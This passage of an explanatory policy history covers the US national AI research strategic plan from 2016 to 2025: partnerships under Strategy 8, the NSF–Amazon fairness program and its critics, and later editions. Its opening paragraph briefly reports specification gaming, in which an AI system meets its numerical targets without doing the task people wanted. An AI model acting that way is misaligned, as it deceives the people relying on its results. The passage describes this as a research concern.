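The new paragraph on long-term risk is much blunter than the old one. It refers to the "existential risk" of developing artificial general intelligence "through self-modifying AI or other means". An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The paragraph adds two other dangers: AI might become so entangled in daily life that it causes large-scale harm nobody can now predict, and a system might learn to meet its numerical targets without doing the task people wanted. The second danger, called specification gaming, is a common result of the goal misspecification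 described in 2016.

But the White House dropped the 2016 task force's four research aims, which were self-monitoring, confinement, value learning and values that resist self-modification. It wrote only that the risks are hard to quantify and "need additional research", though a passage on security does mention the need for ways to measure whether a system's goals match people's. The 2023 text therefore gives officials a stronger reason to fund long-term safety research but less guidance on what to fund.

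By May 2025, the second Trump administration was collecting views on another plan. The technology policy think tank ITIF proposed "unlocking AI" as the guiding goal of federal research in its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD on Development of a National Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Since then, AI systems have begun to do a substantial part of the work of improving AI. People still direct that work, but it is much closer to software improving itself without human programmers than anything that existed in 2016.

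## Why was a strategy on partnerships added, and what became of the plan?

The Select Committee added Strategy 8 because private spending on AI research was growing fast and many people who commented in 2018 wanted the government to work more closely with companies. The 2023 edition kept all eight strategies. In 2025, the second Trump administration set out to rewrite the plan.

### The reasons for an eighth strategy

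The National Science and Technology Council cited "the fast rise of privately funded AI R&D" and industry's rapid adoption of the technology. In its response, MITRE had cited an estimate that American venture capitalists invested $6 billion in AI in 2017, about four times what MITRE thought the government was spending on unclassified AI research. The estimate left out what large companies spent internally. The comparison is rough, because venture capital also pays for sales staff and offices, but the exact ratio doesn't affect MITRE's argument that a plan covering only federal money could not be truly national.

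The summary of the comments, *Trends in Responses to the RFI*, lists public-private collaboration first among its prominent themes. According to its notes, about ten of the 42 respondents asked for some form of collaboration. Most of them were companies or industry groups, and many stood to gain from closer ties. Microsoft wanted more research partnerships, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise wanted the government to lead "moonshot" projects and create a global AI consortium.

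The executive order of February 2019 was probably a cause too, alongside the public comments. Its first objective was to invest in research in collaboration with industry, universities and allies, and the council quoted that passage near the start of Strategy 8. The committee therefore had a reason to add a similar strategy even without the comments.

The council also made a historical argument, tracing two important techniques to federal funding in the 1980s and 1990s: convolutional neural networks, which are widely used to analyze images, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Companies and universities later built on both. But in this history, the government mostly paid for early research and industry took over once it became useful, which is the division of labor the 2016 plan already recommended. One of the council's examples of a "uniquely American" system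 at work was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, although DeepMind, a Google-owned company in London, built it.

### Four kinds of partnership

Strategy 8 describes four common types of partnership:

- Individual projects: university researchers work with an agency, a company or an international organization on a shared problem. The Department of Homeland Security's Silicon Valley program is the closest example in the sidebar, though it invests in start-ups' products and doesn't depend on university researchers.
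- Joint research programs: partners from different sectors fund open research at a stage too early for companies to compete over it. NSF had such a program with the Partnership on AI, an organization that studies AI's effects on society.
- Shared infrastructure: partners contribute money, equipment or services to facilities that many researchers use. The Department of Health and Human Services came close with its Health Tech Sprint, which tried out ways of releasing data for companies to train and test AI.
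- Workforce development: partners help produce teaching materials and bring more kinds of people into technical careers. The sidebar has no example.

The council specified that a partner contributing resources to a joint program generally receives the same rights to inventions as the government has under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. That law lets a university own what it invents with a federal grant, while the government gets a free license to use the invention. A partner company would get a similar license, but it would not own the invention or be able to keep rivals from using it.

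The council offered little other guidance on how to run a partnership. CNA, a nonprofit research organization, had asked the government to define its relationship with industry and academia, and MITRE wanted it to work out how to motivate outsiders to collaborate. HealthITNow, a health technology coalition, proposed tax incentives for partnerships that support AI testing facilities. Strategy 8 includes no incentives or rules on conflicts of interest. It calls for agencies to "continue to pursue and strengthen" partnerships, so it mainly endorses what they were already doing.

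### The alternatives

The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, proposed a different eighth strategy. Hagemann (2018), in *Request for Information Response*, wanted the government to identify rules that "may hinder the research, deployment, and adoption of AI systems". His main example was self-driving cars. DARPA's robot-car races in the 2000s had helped develop the technology, but he thought regulators had started updating vehicle safety standards too late. He also pointed out that the law establishing OSTP makes it responsible for reviewing regulations that interfere with innovation.

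This was a reasonable job for OSTP but didn't fit well in a plan limited to research, and the executive order had since given work on regulation to the budget office. Hagemann answered the point about scope by calling his strategy "a necessary precondition" for the other seven. That is too strong, since a mathematician can work on the theory of machine learning even if an outdated vehicle standard delays a test on public roads.

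Anduril wanted the government to draw in industry by buying companies' products. According to *Trends in Responses to the RFI*, the company considered a good purchasing strategy better than any research funding program so far. It cited SenseTime, an AI company whose largest investors and customers included the Chinese government. Anduril wanted officials to act more like venture capitalists, giving large contracts to talented engineering teams and making fewer small bets.

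Anduril was hoping for such contracts. Its argument is stronger for technology that is nearly ready than for basic research, which has no product to buy. The sidebar for Strategy 8 does include the kind of program Anduril wanted. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, gives companies pilot contracts for commercial technology, and a successful pilot can lead to further contracts with any part of the Defense Department.

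Two other respondents emphasized the limits of public funding. According to the summary, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, asked the government to "invest in areas of market failure", meaning work that would benefit society but that private buyers and investors won't pay for. The Software & Information Industry Association, in its *Comments on the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018), similarly wanted federal money to meet needs that companies "cannot or should not satisfy". Its two formal recommendations were that every federal AI program assess its possible effects on jobs and include an ethical assessment suited to its field.

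SIIA supported partnerships for urgent research priorities, and Amazon Web Services' *AI RFI Response 2018* (2018) asked for the plan to reinforce collaboration among government, universities and companies. The response also called the commercial cloud, which Amazon sells, "essential" for sharing large datasets.

### Does Strategy 8 fit the plan's own rule?

The update keeps the 2016 rule that federal research should concentrate on areas industry is "unlikely to address" on its own. Strategy 8 directs agencies toward "areas of mutual interest to government, industry, and academia". The two aims can conflict, since a company interested in a subject may be willing to pay for the research itself.

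Suppose a research project costs $1 million and a company expects to gain only $400,000 from it, because competitors will also use the results. The company won't fund the project alone, but it might contribute $300,000 if the government paid the rest. The partnership produces research that industry would not have funded alone, and it costs taxpayers less than a full grant. If the company expected to gain $2 million, it would probably pay for the whole project itself, and a federal contribution would only save it money.

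Strategy 8 is therefore compatible with the rule if agencies choose projects of the first sort, but the council didn't explain how to recognize them. It could have required agencies to ask what a partner was already funding, or what the partner would do without federal help. Kratsios warned in his letter against needlessly duplicating industry's investments, but Strategy 8 doesn't include a test for this.

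### The fairness program with Amazon

NSF's program with Amazon on fairness in AI shows how difficult this can be. The update mentions the program only indirectly, through a footnote on partnerships with industry under Strategy 1. NSF and Amazon announced the program before the update came out, and the first full proposals were due on 25 June 2019, four days after the update's release.

The National Science Foundation's *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* (2019) sets out the terms of the collaboration. The foundation expected to make six to nine awards to universities and nonprofits in the first round, worth $7.6 million in total. Amazon could not take part in the review, observe it or see the proposals. It would receive only summary figures, such as the number of applications. Its researchers could advise a project only with the award winners'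 consent, and nobody had to use Amazon's software or share unpublished results with the company.

After the selection, the National Science Foundation and Amazon would tell the winners how they had divided the cost and ask for revised budgets. Amazon paid its share through its own contract or gift to each project, separately from the federal grant.

Critics objected that a company was helping to fund research on a problem in its own products. VentureBeat's *Will Amazon’s cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research* cited an MIT study in which Amazon's image-recognition software had trouble identifying the sex of people with darker skin. Amazon disputed the findings. Nicholas Weber, who taught at the University of Washington, complained that Amazon was taking advantage of the foundation's respected peer-review system and said the company should instead "just give money to the National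 Science Foundation."

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, made a broader objection in *Nature*, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI* (2019) quotes. He accepted that companies should contribute to decisions about the future of AI, but he objected to letting them "frame research on how their systems impact society". He wanted public money for independent research and wanted governments to make companies share enough data for outsiders to hold them accountable.

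AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reproduces the foundation's emailed reply. The foundation repeated that Amazon would not choose the winners and said it expected the results to include open-source tools, public datasets and widely accessible publications. It also argued that partnerships bring real-world problems to university researchers and that many other companies and agencies would benefit from work on fairness.

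This addressed the suspicion that Amazon would pick favorable projects better than it addressed Benkler's worry about who decides what to study. According to the call for proposals, funded projects "will enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". A researcher who suspects that some systems should not be used at all might reasonably wonder whether to apply. The program also required "computational innovation", which would make it hard to get money for a plain audit of an existing product, and it didn't oblige Amazon to release any data. But it also invited methods for detecting bias in systems already in use and proofs that some definitions of fairness contradict each other, which a company interested only in good publicity would have had little reason to request.

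According to the call for proposals, researchers could apply separately to the Amazon Research Awards, which also supported work on fairness in AI. Amazon was therefore already willing to pay for some of this research without the government, which is relevant to the plan's funding rule. The best case for the federal share is that it paid for things Amazon's own program might not have provided, such as independent selection and an expectation of open results.

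The program ran for its planned three years. NSF and Amazon were each to contribute about $10 million, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* counted 21 projects in the first two years. Thirteen more followed in 2022, with up to $9.5 million in funding, according to the National Science Foundation (2022) and Amazon Science's announcement of the awards. The subjects included bias in hiring, fairness in medicine and more accessible speech recognition.

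These 34 projects show that the partners kept their financial commitment. They don't settle Benkler's objection, because nobody can count the projects that researchers never proposed.

### Later partnerships

The National AI Research Institutes are the clearest later example of the plan in use. Each is a group of universities and other organizations working on a common theme, such as AI for agriculture. NSF first invited proposals in October 2019, about four months after the update, and announced the first seven institutes in August 2020, at about $20 million each over five years. Other federal agencies helped fund the institutes, and Amazon, Google, Intel and Accenture joined them for the second round.

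The foundation's call for proposals cites the 2019 update to support long-term investment in AI research (Strategy 1), but the institutes also fit Strategy 8. In BSA (2022), a software trade association praised them for bringing researchers from several universities together with experts from industry, government and nonprofit groups.

The National AI Research Resource is meant to give academic researchers computing power, data and AI models that they could not afford themselves. NSF began a pilot in January 2024 with ten other agencies and 25 outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Nvidia. The pilot matches the third type of partnership in Strategy 8, and the council had written in 2019 that the country needed to invest in shared computing. However, the pilot's official origins are a task force that Congress created to design the resource and an order from President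 Biden in October 2023 to start the pilot.

Critics of the pilot had a concern much like Benkler's. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, told Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program* (2024) that "all roads kind of lead back to a small handful of large tech firms". If the government can supply researchers with computing power only through those companies, a program intended to widen access may also bring the companies new customers. Donated computing helps a university laboratory that would otherwise have none, but the laboratory may build its work around one company's products and have to pay for them when the donation ends.

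### From the 2020 Act to the 2023 edition

No law required a national AI research plan in 2019. Congress introduced that requirement in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defense bill that became law on 1 January 2021 over President Trump's veto. The Act requires a committee of federal agencies to produce a strategic plan within two years and update it at least every three years. The plan must contain goals, priorities and metrics for judging how agencies carry out the program, and must cover long-term research, ethical and safety questions, datasets, computing facilities and training.

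The demand for metrics addressed the weakness MITRE had identified in 2018. The Act also gave the research institutes a legal basis and required each to be a partnership of public and private organizations.

The White House asked for comments on a new edition in early 2022. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology offered 15 recommendations in CSET (2022). The Biden administration published the new edition in May 2023, almost five months after the Act's deadline. It kept all eight strategies with small changes to their titles, such as describing the research in Strategy 1 as "fundamental and responsible".

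It also added a ninth strategy, on international collaboration in AI research. The 2019 update had included international partners in Strategy 8, along with companies and universities. A separate strategy made sense because cooperating with a foreign government raises questions about security and shared values that a contract with an American company usually doesn't.

### The attempt to replace the plan

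In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked for comments on how to rewrite the 2023 edition. It wanted a plan that would keep the United States dominant in AI and focus on the federal government's unique role in research over the next three to five years. The 2016 task force had also given that role as its reason for having a plan. ITIF supported a new direction, observing that the plan "has always reflected the priorities of the administration". BSA (2025) asked the government to expand the research resource pilot and continue international coordination.

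The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, covering regulation, data centers and foreign policy as well as research. In it, the White House directed OSTP to publish a new research plan that would include two priorities. The first was basic research that could lead to new kinds of AI. The second was interpretability, control and robustness (understanding how AI systems work, keeping them under human direction and making them reliable), which corresponds closely to Strategy 4.

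The Action Plan also directed OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI innovation and adoption. Hagemann's rejected strategy, proposed seven years earlier, would have had OSTP lead almost the same review.

The Act's three-year limit, counted from the 2023 edition, expired in May 2026. It is unconfirmed whether OSTP had published the new plan by December 2026. All eight strategies of 2019 survive in the 2023 edition, but their future under the current administration is less certain. The Action Plan has sections on basic research, safety, datasets, evaluation and the workforce, which correspond to Strategies 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7. It also supports the research resource, a partnership of the kind described in Strategy 8. It has no section on human-AI collaboration as a research field (Strategy 2). Strategy 3, on ethical, legal and societal implications, looks the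 most likely to be dropped, because the Action Plan has no fairness research program and directs NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risks.
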